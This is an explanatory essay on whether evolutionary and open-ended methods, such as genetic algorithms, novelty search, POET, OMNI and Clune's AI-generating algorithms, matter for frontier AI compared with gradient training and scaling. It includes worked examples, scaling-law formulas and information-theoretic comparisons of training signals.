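# Whether evolutionary and open-ended methods matter for frontier AI capabilities

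## How frontier models are trained, and what evolutionary and open-ended methods are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers build them mainly by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors. Evolutionary methods make many variants of something, measure each one, and build the next round of variants from those that did well. Open-ended methods are closely related, and are designed to keep producing new and increasingly complex things, with no final goal at which the process stops. Some researchers think these methods offer the fastest way to machines with general intelligence, while others regard them as a useful supplement to gradient-based training, or as a sideline. Their importance may differ from one part of the development process to another.

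### From gradients to a working agent

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the search for good values of those weights. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by it. If w is 3, the input is 2 and the right answer is 10, the network outputs 6, and the error, measured as the squared difference, is 16. Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes as w rises. Near w = 3, the error falls at a rate of 16 per unit of w, so w should increase. A small step to 3.16 reduces the error to about 13.5, and the program repeats the calculation from there. The gradient of a real network is the list of these rates, one per weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

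Backpropagation computes the list. The network first processes an example, and the program compares its output with the target. The program then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. One backward pass gives the rates for all the weights. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described the procedure in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986) and reported that the network's inner layers came to represent important features of the task.

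Developers rarely release the data and decisions behind their models, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole process for six open models. The team works at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and its largest model has about 375 billion weights. The proportions below come from this one team, and closed laboratories may divide their effort differently.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The flagship model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. At each position the model predicts the next token, and backpropagation uses the prediction error to adjust the weights slightly. Midtraining then continues with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully and including long documents and records of agents at work. *Priming Base Models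 for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that 500 billion tokens of midtraining raised one model's scores on three software-engineering benchmarks by 3.5 to 7 points, with identical fine-tuning afterwards.

Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains the model on its own attempts. The K2 Team gave the model a task, let it try between 8 and 128 times depending on the subject, and had a verifier score each attempt. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four attempts succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the successes become +1 and the failures −1. A gradient step then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all attempts score the same, the group provides no training signal and the program discards it.

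When the answer is a number or a program that must pass tests, the verifier can be a short piece of code. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) credits such checkable rewards with strong gains in reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code. For other tasks, such as preparing documents, the K2 Team used a second language model as judge. The team trained five specialist models this way, merged their weights into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is gradient training on demonstrations of good behaviour.

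A finished model only produces text. A scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model, turns it into an agent without changing its weights. In the K2 Team's search tasks, for instance, the scaffold offered a search tool, a tool that fetched the full text of a page, and an action for submitting the answer. It ran whichever one the model's output called for and passed the result back. Because RL on agent tasks already needs a scaffold, the team randomly varied tool names and prompt wording to keep the model from depending on one version. Unfamiliar scaffold formats were still among the merged model's weak points.

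### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm needs candidates, a way to alter them, and a score for each, called its fitness. It does not use gradients. The program, test suite or model that assigns the score is called the evaluator. A teaching handout, *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, uses an example from Goldberg that is small enough to follow by hand. The task is to find the whole number from 0 to 31 with the largest square. The answer is 31, but the algorithm uses only the scores to find it. Each candidate is a string of five binary digits, and the algorithm starts with four random candidates.

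| Candidate | Binary string | Fitness (its square) | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 01101 | 169 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 24 | 11000 | 576 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 8 | 01000 | 64 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 19 | 10011 | 361 | 1.23 | 1 |

Selection here is random, with each candidate's chance proportional to its fitness. The number 24 has about half of the total fitness and gets two of the four places, while 8 drops out. The selected candidates are then paired for crossover, which joins the front of one parent to the back of the other. Cutting 13 and 24 after the fourth binary digit and swapping the ends gives 12 and 25. Cutting 24 and 19 after the second digit gives 27 and 16. Average fitness rises from 293 to 439, and the best fitness from 576 to 729.

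The next draw shows why mutation is necessary. It eliminates 12, the only remaining candidate with a 1 as its middle digit. Every surviving parent has a 0 there, so crossover alone can no longer produce anything above 27. Mutation occasionally flips a random digit. If it flips the middle digit of 27, the result is 11111, or 31, which has the maximum fitness of 961. Flipping the first digit of 27 would instead give the number 11, which has a fitness of 121 and would probably be removed in a later round of selection.

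The same loop works on neural networks, where it is called neuroevolution, the subject of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Risi, Tang and colleagues. One might start with 100 random sets of weights, keep the best 20, and fill the other 80 places with recombined and mutated copies of those. Since the loop never needs a slope, it also suits things that cannot change by tiny amounts, such as the wiring of a network or the text of a program. It needs a great many trials, because a fitness score doesn't show which weight to change. In *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, a 2019 Quanta Magazine feature, Risto Miikkulainen, who co-wrote the textbook, named the amount of computation as one of the method's biggest drawbacks.

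### Archives and the search for novelty

In the toy problem, anything that loses a round is permanently discarded, as the middle digit of 12 was. An archive prevents this by storing past candidates, including some that are not the current best, so that new candidates can descend from them.

Go-Explore, a system that Uber AI Labs built for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, shows that a program can play well with little more than an archive. It stored every new game situation it reached, along with the actions that led there. It then repeatedly picked a stored situation, acted at random from there, and stored whatever was new, replacing an old route when it found a faster one. According to Quanta Magazine, it beat the best algorithms and the human world record without a neural network or a reward for making progress. However, it did this in a game, where trying again is easy.

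Archives matter because the ancestors of a good solution often score badly. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap. The fingers come free only after one pushes them together, so a score for pulling them apart would reward the wrong move. The paper calls a problem "deceptive" when following the score leads to a dead end. Methods that keep the population diverse can help, but the paper calls it an open question whether any method that relies on the score alone can succeed when the score is uninformative enough.

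Their alternative, novelty search, is an evolutionary method without a goal. It selects the candidates whose behaviour differs most from the nearest behaviours already seen. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) explains that the archive of past behaviours starts empty and that a behaviour enters it only if its novelty exceeds a threshold. Suppose a robot's behaviour in a maze is defined as the place where it ends up, and the archive already holds several robots that stopped against the wall nearest the exit. Another robot that stops half a metre from them has a novelty score of about half a metre. One that ends six metres away in an empty corridor scores about six, even if the corridor leads away from the exit. A search that rewarded closeness to the exit would rank the two the other way round.

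Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated wheeled robots in a maze, running each method 40 times from scratch. Selecting for closeness to the exit produced a robot that solved the maze in 3 runs, while selecting for novelty did so in 39. Novelty search also evolved two-legged walkers that went significantly further than those evolved for walking. These results are strong, but the problems were small, and heading for the exit in this maze led into dead ends. The method also depends heavily on how the experimenter describes behaviour, because a poor description can make quite different behaviours look identical. Lehman and Stanley did not present it as a solution to every problem.

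Novelty search also stays within the problem it is given, so someone has to supply the maze. Open-ended methods try to remove this restriction, often by letting the problems change along with the solutions. POET, a 2019 algorithm from Uber AI Labs, evolved obstacle courses alongside the two-legged robots that had to cross them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if what it produces is both new to an observer and something the observer can learn from. The second condition excludes random noise, which is new at every moment.

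### Where variation and selection can act

Six parts of the development process offer something to vary and something to score.

| Part | What varies | What can supply the fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The number, type and connection of a network's layers | Performance after a full or shortened training run |
| Weights | The numbers themselves, or the proportions in which developers merge several trained models | Score on a task or benchmark |
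| Training environments | Tasks, simulated worlds, levels of difficulty | How much a learner improves by practising there |
| Programs | Source code, for example of an algorithm | Tests, running time, a mathematical check |
| Scaffolds | Prompts, tools, memory, control code | Success rate of the agent, with its weights fixed |
| Research process | Hypotheses, experiments, training recipes | Results of the experiments, or a reviewer's judgement |

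Language models have changed how variants can be produced in several of these rows. Changing a random character in a computer program almost always breaks it, but a language model can rewrite the program so that it still makes sense. Hughes and colleagues describe foundation models, which are large pretrained models used for many tasks, as general mutation operators. They add that these models can also help choose which variants to explore further, because they have learned what people find interesting.

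Ordinary training involves much selection. The K2 Team chose its mix of pretraining data by comparing predicted benchmark scores. For its reasoning specialist, it dropped every task that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts, then kept 7,500 of the hardest that remained. RL samples many attempts and reinforces the better ones. An evolutionary method, in the sense used here, needs variation, selection and inheritance, meaning that what is selected becomes the parent of altered copies. These training steps lack inheritance, because the hard tasks aren't used to generate harder ones and the RL attempts are used only to calculate a gradient for one set of weights. Without the inheritance requirement, every choice between two designs would count as evolution.

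### Three possible answers

Researchers disagreed about how important these methods were well before language models dominated the field. In a 2019 Quanta Magazine feature, Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, held that open-ended discovery was probably the fastest path to artificial general intelligence, with algorithms designing both the networks and the environments in which they learn. Raia Hadsell of DeepMind called the same line of work important because it was "complementary" to deep learning. Clune's view would make these methods the main route to new capability, while Hadsell's remark fits better with a role as one component among several. A sceptic could instead argue that they are marginal.

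We can distinguish the three by asking what would happen if a developer removed every evolutionary and open-ended method from its pipeline and spent the money and effort saved on more gradient training, design by hand, or random search instead.

If evolutionary and open-ended methods are marginal, frontier capability would be about the same without them. We would expect their reported advantages to disappear in comparisons with equal budgets, and leading developers to lose little by not using them.

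If evolutionary and open-ended methods are a component of the pipeline, removing them makes it slower, more expensive or somewhat worse, but gradient training still supplies most of the ability. Evidence for this would include an evolved piece of code that cut the cost of a training run by a tenth, or a set of evolved tasks that made RL more effective.

If evolutionary and open-ended methods are the main route to new capability, removing them would eliminate most of it. Gradient training might still be a step in producing every candidate system, but variation and selection would drive the improvement from one generation to the next. The importance of a method can also differ between parts of a system. It might be marginal for producing weights but a component of the process that produces programs.

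The share of computing power that each method uses is a poor guide to how much it contributes. A search over network designs that trains every candidate by gradient descent uses nearly all its computing power on gradient descent, even if all the improvement comes from the search. When a language model writes the variants, it is just as easy to give the search too much credit, because the model's own ability may account for the result. The fair comparison is with the same model, given the same number of attempts and the same evaluator, but without building on earlier attempts.

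"New capability" is also ambiguous, since a method can make a system more reliable at tasks it could already do or enable it to do new ones. The K2 Team measured both effects of RL on its specialist for office-style work. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share of tasks that the model failed in all of 32 attempts fell from 9.3% to 1.9%. Most of the gain was therefore in reliability, although the model also solved some tasks for the first time. Evaluating an evolved program or scaffold requires the same two measurements, with repeated independent attempts by the unaided model as the baseline.

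## The AI-generating algorithms thesis and the case for scaling

Jeff Clune's view that open-ended discovery is probably the fastest path to general intelligence rests on an argument he made at length in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019). He proposed building an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, a system that learns its own architecture, learning algorithm and training environments, and so produces general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. He contrasted it with what he called the manual path, on which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then work out how to combine them. His "very partial" list of possible blocks has dozens of entries. He doubted that small teams publishing a few papers a year could ever fit so many blocks together, because one that works well with some blocks may fail with others.

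### The premises

Clune's argument begins with the history of machine learning, and his clearest example is computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision systems by hand. They then designed features, such as edge detectors, and trained an algorithm to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to train the whole system, including the features, and it performed better and adapted to more tasks. Speech recognition and translation followed the same course.

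Clune expects the trend to continue and extend to machine learning methods themselves. He pointed out that an architecture search algorithm had produced the best network at the time for ImageNet, an image classification benchmark that human designers had already worked on intensively. This part of his argument is weaker than the historical part. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-made ones inside a training procedure that people had designed, and it doesn't follow that a program can also learn the procedure. People invented the transformer, the network design behind most leading language models, in 2017.

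The remaining premise is that biological evolution, a simple process that began with the simplest replicators, eventually produced the human mind. Clune therefore regards learning everything as the only approach that we know can work. But this proves only that such a process can succeed with a planet and billions of years. Clune acknowledges that evolution took enormous computation, and bets that researchers can extract its principles and run them with far less.

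Before the rise of foundation models, enthusiasts for open-endedness admitted in an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly that no evolutionary algorithm showed "even a hint" of nature's endless creativity. Even the sophisticated ones soon stopped finding anything new. The enthusiasts reasonably treated this as a reason to study the problem harder, but it also means that the existence proof had no working small-scale version.

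### Three pillars

Clune divided the work of building an AI-GA into three "pillars". One is architecture, where an outer search generates network structures and keeps those that learn best.

Another is the learning algorithm. Some methods keep gradient descent and look for good starting weights. They train briefly on a task, measure the result, and compute gradients back through the whole training run to adjust the starting weights. After many tasks, the network can learn a new one in a few gradient steps. Other methods train a network with memory on a wide range of tasks until it can learn a new one through its internal activity, with its weights fixed. In both cases a slow, wasteful outer process produces a fast learner, much as evolution produced animals that learn within a lifetime.

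Clune considered training environments the hardest and least studied pillar. He thought that choosing a target and generating tasks that lead towards it would fail for anything as ambitious as general intelligence. Breeding bacteria for high IQ scores would get nowhere, since all of them would fail the test equally. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster wouldn't have produced the microwave oven either, because the technology came from radar. He preferred to generate an ever-growing set of challenges together with their solutions, as POET did with obstacle courses, and expected general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to some of them.

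Generating challenges requires a way to decide which ones are worthwhile, and in 2019 Clune had no settled answer. His most promising idea was to reward environments that agents trained elsewhere master faster than beginners do, provided the environments are neither too easy nor too hard to learn from.

Clune insisted that AI-GAs are "*not*" an evolutionary approach, because gradients, reinforcement learning or other optimisers could also drive the outer loop. He added that many machine learning researchers had written evolution off and might dismiss his idea by association. So even if someone built a successful AI-GA, we would still have to ask how much of its success came from variation and selection.

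### Which path arrives first

Clune thought the AI-GA path was more likely to reach general AI first, but with "high uncertainty", and he said that either path could get there first. He expected AI-GAs to make good use of growing computing power and to need fewer building blocks. Their drawback was the amount of computing power they required. He said that the manual path made better use of the computing power then available, but that a sudden abundance of computing power would greatly raise his confidence in the AI-GA path.

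He also predicted that the manual path would produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term. The success of hand-designed pipelines since 2019 is therefore what he expected. However, he didn't say when AI-GAs would overtake the manual path, so that prediction is hard to test.

### The case for scaling

The rival view is that a fairly simple pipeline designed by people will keep improving with more data and computing power. The view's main quantitative support is scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs.

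Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and measured their loss, meaning their average error in predicting the next token. When they divided the computation well between model size and training, the loss fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. Some of their trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. They also found that the network's width and depth mattered little within a wide range, which suggests that searching over them would have gained little. Their result doesn't rule out better designs of a quite different kind.

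Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of model size and data:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and data. A and B are constants. Doubling the number of weights shrinks the middle term by about 21%, and doubling the data shrinks the last term by about 18%. Increasing only the weights or only the data soon stops helping, because the other term remains. The team used this to train a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed an earlier model with 280 billion weights that had used about the same computation on much less data.

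These laws let a developer estimate the benefit of a large training run before paying for it. Open-ended systems had no equally dependable way to predict progress. Hughes and colleagues report that AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, began to gain fewer new abilities after about a month of training. A larger agent and a richer set of tasks would have prolonged the gains, but someone would have had to provide them.

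Scaling laws have limits too. They predict loss, which is an average over text, so they can't be used to predict which new tasks a model will manage. The returns also diminish, and the formula applies only if more good data is available, which Hughes and colleagues doubted in 2024.

### Two readings of "The Bitter Lesson"

Both camps appeal to Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which he concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the long run. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers built their own knowledge of the field into their systems. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and methods that relied on more computation overtook those systems. Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

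Advocates of scaling can point to learning, since next-token prediction contains no theory of grammar or chemistry and gradient descent turns more computation into a better model. Advocates of AI-GAs can point to Sutton's advice to build in only "meta-methods" that discover the complexity of the world. He wrote that the search for good approximations to that complexity "should be by our methods, not by us". On this reading, hand-designed architectures and training recipes are the latest kind of human knowledge that will be replaced. Clune cited Sutton in support of AI-GAs.

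The essay doesn't settle the matter. Sutton's examples of search come from board games, where a program looks through possible moves, and success there doesn't show that an evolutionary search over training recipes would work. His advice also fits pretraining poorly, since he wanted agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on trillions of tokens of human writing contains much of what people have discovered. The essay does offer a way to judge a method, by whether it keeps improving as computation grows. Pretraining has done so over a very wide range, which open-ended methods have yet to do.

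### The record since 2019

Scaling has been the more successful approach so far. The leading general-purpose systems came from pretraining on human data followed by reinforcement learning. The K2 Team's account of its six models shows that this was still the basic recipe in 2026. People on that team decided the order of the training stages, the rules for selecting tasks and how to combine the specialist models.

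Two of Clune's expectations now look doubtful. He feared that the manual path might need hundreds of building blocks and a long struggle to combine them, but developers made substantial progress by scaling up a fairly short list. He also described AI-GAs as "a bet on learning in simulated worlds", but the most general systems learned mainly from human-written text. He partly allowed for this by suggesting that an environment generator with internet access could speed things up.

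The same record gives less support to the idea that pretraining alone is enough. The K2 Team's office-work specialist model became much more reliable through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Developers have thus moved some way towards systems that generate their own training experience, although people still choose most of the tasks.

### Foundation models as the missing ingredient

Clune has since revised the thesis to take advantage of pretraining. In his lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, he says it is possible to build an AI-GA "without a planet-sized computer" by starting from large human datasets.

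His example is Video PreTraining, a 2022 project in the video game *Minecraft*. Online videos show what players see but not which keys they press, so the team trained a small model to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and used it to label about 70,000 hours of video. A larger network learned to imitate those actions, and reinforcement learning then trained it to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a human player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Reinforcement learning could improve the imitating agent because it already behaved sensibly enough to earn some rewards, which an agent acting at random would almost never do.

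Foundation models may also help decide what is worth learning. Earlier systems often selected tasks on which the agent was improving, but an agent can improve forever at something pointless, such as reciting more digits of pi. Formulas that reward novelty fail in similar ways. An agent rewarded for new sights may stare at a television showing static, and one rewarded for new movements may twitch endlessly.

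*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model instead. The program first weights each task by how quickly the agent's success rate is changing. The language model then reads a list of what the agent already does well and predicts which other tasks a person would find interesting, and the program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. One test, in a simplified version of *Minecraft*, mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring variations, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult tasks. If the agent were improving equally fast on all the interesting and boring tasks and not at all on the difficult ones, boring tasks would take up 86% of its practice without the language model. With a language model that classified every task correctly, they would take up about 0.6%.

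The method outperformed both random task selection and selection by learning progress alone. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were obvious repetitions. The result shows that a language model can recognise such repetitions, which is useful but falls well short of recognising a promising new direction. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) went further by having a model write new environments as code and compare each one with similar tasks in an archive before accepting it.

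A sense of what is interesting that is borrowed from humans might also inherit their blind spots. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) examined the related question of whether artificial agents are capable of fruitful unguided discovery. It used vision-language models in place of the human users of Picbreeder, a website where people had bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked.

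The revised thesis is more plausible but less independent of scaling. Its central ingredient is now the main product of scaling, and better pretraining should also improve open-ended search.

### Is open-endedness essential?

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the stronger claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They define open-endedness using an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of items and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items.

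- **Novelty:** for every t and every later item T, there is some T′ after T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the sequence always makes item T easier to predict.

Their informal example is a student reading a research laboratory's papers. Suppose the student has read up to paper t and predicts paper T with an error equal to the number of steps between them, so that ℓ(t, T) = T − t.

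| Papers read | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 | Error on paper 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The error increases along each row, so the papers are novel, and decreases down each column, so they are learnable. If both patterns continue forever, the laboratory is open-ended for this student. Television static is not novel, even though every frame is different, because the observer learns the overall pattern of the noise and later frames get no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels is not learnable, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

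Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is essential to superhuman intelligence. On their account, a superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any human. Humans accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses us across the board must be able to do this too. They add that a model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, and that more data of the same kind is unlikely to change this.

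The conclusion is close to true by definition if inventing things indefinitely is one of the tasks, and doesn't follow otherwise. A program that played perfect Go with one fixed strategy would beat every human and never produce a new strategy, so a system can be superhuman without being open-ended. One could imagine the same for a long list of tasks.

The choice of observer is another problem. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers, and they accept that an average Go player eventually stops learning from a superhuman program because its play becomes too strange. A superhuman intelligence could fail their definition in the same way if it became too advanced for us to learn from. They reply that such a system would interest humans only as far as we could learn to understand it. This is a good reason to want open-endedness that people can follow, but it doesn't show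 that superhuman intelligence must be open-ended.

Even if a superhuman system must be open-ended, developers might not need open-ended methods to build one. The paper's argument on this point is more modest than its title. It grants that a sufficient dataset could exist but calls it "unlikely" that anyone could collect one efficiently in advance, because records of discovery seldom include the trial and error. It also concedes that regular retraining and a model's ability to respond to new context weaken the claim that foundation models can't be open-ended. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls open-endedness a "promising path" beyond static datasets, which is easier to defend.

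In 2024 Hughes and colleagues also predicted that progress from scaling on passive data alone would soon level off. Frontier models were still improving in 2026, but by then developers had added a lot of reinforcement learning, so the improvement was not a clean test of the forecast.

### Whether there are still two paths

Pretraining and learning from generated experience no longer separate the two camps. Clune expected hybrids from the start. He wrote that if the manual path came down to learning everything from a few basic principles, it would look more like an AI-GA, and that this would validate his approach. That is too generous to the thesis, because almost any simple and successful pipeline would then count in its favour, including one that people designed and scaled up without any outer search.

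A more useful distinction is who changes the pipeline between one generation of models and the next. On the manual path, people read the results and choose the next architecture, data mixture and set of tasks. In an AI-GA, an algorithm makes those changes and builds on the ones that worked. A laboratory can automate only some of these choices. It might generate its training environments automatically for years while still designing its networks by hand. Automation also needn't involve evolution, since a language model could propose each change from scratch, without keeping an archive or deriving new designs from earlier ones.

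## How much each training signal teaches, and what it costs

An algorithm has to learn from its attempts which changes to keep, whichever part of the pipeline it changes. Gradient training dominates largely because it gets so much information from each attempt. Information theory gives a rough way to compare it with the alternatives by measuring that information in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

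### Bits per trial

In pretraining, every token gives an error signal, so a document of 10,000 tokens gives 10,000 of them. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of p, seeing that token conveys −log₂ p bits, which is 3 bits for a probability of 1/8 and about 10 bits for 1/1,000. One backward pass then turns the error into a separate correction for every weight. Some of the bits come from randomness in the text that no model could predict, so not all of them are useful.

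RL with a pass/fail reward gives one signal per episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task. If the model succeeds with probability p, an episode conveys on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits.

The pass/fail result of one attempt carries an average of 1 bit of information when the success rate p is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. A success on such a hard task is informative, but 99 attempts in 100 fail and provide almost no information. With groups of eight attempts and a success rate of 1%, the K2 Team's program would discard 92% of the groups because they contain no successes.

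A pass/fail reward gives less information per token on longer tasks. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks at the limit of what OpenAI's o3 could do, which take a person about an hour and a half. By the paper's guess, one attempt takes about a million output tokens, so a pass/fail reward would give less than one bit per million tokens.

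Choosing the best of k candidates takes k evaluations and conveys at most log₂ k bits, because there are only k possible outcomes. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) uses this kind of count to prove lower bounds on how long some evolutionary algorithms take. If an algorithm makes λ altered copies of one parent each round and keeps only the best-ranked of the λ+1 candidates, it gains at most log₂(λ+1) bits per round.

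| Signal | Most it can convey | Per token or evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining token to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| One pass/fail episode, p = 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One pass/fail episode, p = 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Best 1 of 2 candidates | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Best 20 of 100 candidates | 69 bits | 0.69 bits |
| Best 1 of 1,000 candidates | 10 bits | 0.01 bits |

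Keeping only one winner from a large group discards most of the information that a complete ranking could convey. *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2016) puts the limit for ranking m candidates at log₂ m! bits, or about 8,500 bits for 1,000 candidates. But much of a ranking can be redundant. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (2011) shows that in one problem, where an algorithm must find a hidden string of binary digits, ranking m guesses reveals at most m − 1 of the digits.

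Selection should therefore compete with RL far better than with pretraining. A well-designed selection scheme can get about as many bits from an evaluation as RL gets from a pass/fail episode, while pretraining gets thousands of times more from the same number of tokens. RL still has the advantage of using backpropagation to find which weights to change, which this bit count doesn't include.

### Checking the count against experiments

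If RL conveys few bits, a very small change to a model should hold everything it teaches. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested this using LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. The lab trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the training conveyed at most about 320,000 bits. RL on an add-on with only 3 million weights worked as well as RL on the whole model. In supervised fine-tuning, small add-ons fell behind full fine-tuning when the dataset exceeded their capacity. These results match what the bit count predicts, although the experiment didn't measure the bits directly.

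By the same calculation, the 5.3 million episodes used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero conveyed at most 5.3 million bits. If each token conveyed just one bit, the K2 Team's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens would convey nearly three million times as much.

Yet RL often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation it calls speculative. Most of the bits in pretraining concern tokens that don't affect whether a task succeeds, while the RL reward concerns only success. According to the essay, supervised training on a model's own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though it gives an error signal on every token. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to their value for a particular task. But a few relevant bits can't teach a language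 from scratch, and RL works only once pretraining has made success attainable.

The same should be true of selection, since a fitness score also measures the goal directly. How far selection can get depends on how much it has to specify. Picking one of 1,000 training recipes takes about 10 bits, and setting five numbers to one of 100 values each takes about 33. Specifying a billion weights at one bit each takes a billion bits, so a search that gained 10 bits from every 1,000 candidates would need 100 billion candidates. It would need fewer if many settings worked, but selection is clearly better suited to small objects, or to small changes in a pretrained model, than to learning everything from scratch. A direct test would compare RL with evolution strategies on the same pretrained model. Evolution strategies try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well.

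### What the bounds leave out

A pass/fail reward is about the least informative feedback an evaluator can give. If a program is run on 100 tests, the number it passes has 101 possible values and can convey up to 6.7 bits. The list of which tests it failed can convey up to 100 bits. RL can also use partial scores, so they don't favour selection in particular.

Written feedback can be richer still. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a learner guessing how a coin will land. Telling the learner only whether it guessed right conveys one bit, while telling it that the guess was too optimistic and that the coin seems to favour tails lets it rule out many more hypotheses. A language model that rewrites prompts or programs can use such a comment, but random mutation can't.

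The bounds also ignore knowledge built into the source of the variants. When a language model writes the variants, pretraining has in effect eliminated most of the hopeless ones before evaluation, so a few bits of selection can produce a large improvement.

### The price of a candidate

The compute a search needs is roughly the number of candidates multiplied by the compute needed to evaluate one. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) say in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that evaluation is typically the most compute-intensive part of an evolutionary algorithm. Evaluating a prompt means running a trained model on some tasks, but evaluating a network design or a mixture of pretraining data usually means training a model.

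Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidates, and each test costs 1% of a frontier training run. The search costs as much as ten full runs. If each test costs 0.001% of a run, the search costs 1% of one run. If the best candidate makes later training runs 10% cheaper, the cheap search saves ten times its cost on the first run, while the expensive one needs 100 runs to break even.

### Small proxies

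Developers therefore search with proxies, such as smaller models, shorter training runs or easier tasks, but the best candidate on the proxy may not be the best at full size. For example, suppose the losses of two hypothetical designs fall with computation C, where C = 1 is the computation used by one small test. Design A has a loss of 3.0 × C^−0.04, and design B has a loss of 3.3 × C^−0.05.

| Size of training run | Loss of A | Loss of B |
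|---|---|---|
| Small test, 0.001% of the full run | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| Larger test, 1% of the full run | 2.28 | 2.34 |
| Full run | 1.89 | 1.86 |

Design A does better in both tests, but design B does better in the full run. A search would therefore choose the wrong design, even with the proxy that brings its total compute to that of ten frontier runs.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that most biologically plausible substitutes for backpropagation worked well in small networks but failed badly in larger ones. It suggests that these methods optimised a slightly wrong objective, which does little harm in a small model but holds back a large one. The essay gives no figures, so this is an informed recollection rather than a measurement. If it is right, small tests will also tend to reject methods that are noisy but aim at the right objective, even though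 more computation can average out the noise.

Chance is a problem even when the proxy is good. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good, and random variation shifts each measured score by about half a point. The top scorer will typically appear 1.6 points better than average, and that advantage will disappear when the developer tests it again. Small models may also fail every difficult task, like the IQ-tested bacteria in Clune's example, and then the developer can't use their scores to tell them apart.

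A sensible compromise is to test in stages. A developer could try 1,000 candidates at 0.001% of a run each and then the best ten at 1% each, for a total of 11% of a run. The second stage would catch most candidates that did well in the first by luck, but it wouldn't bring back a design like B if the first had already eliminated it.

### What biological evolution spent

The most ambitious use of selection would be to evolve general intelligence from scratch, as nature did. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the computation needed to train an AI that would transform the world. One of her hypotheses, the evolution anchor, bases the estimate on the computation done during evolution since the first neurons. Its median was about 10⁴¹ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Her estimates based on existing neural networks had medians from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and she gave them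 more weight.
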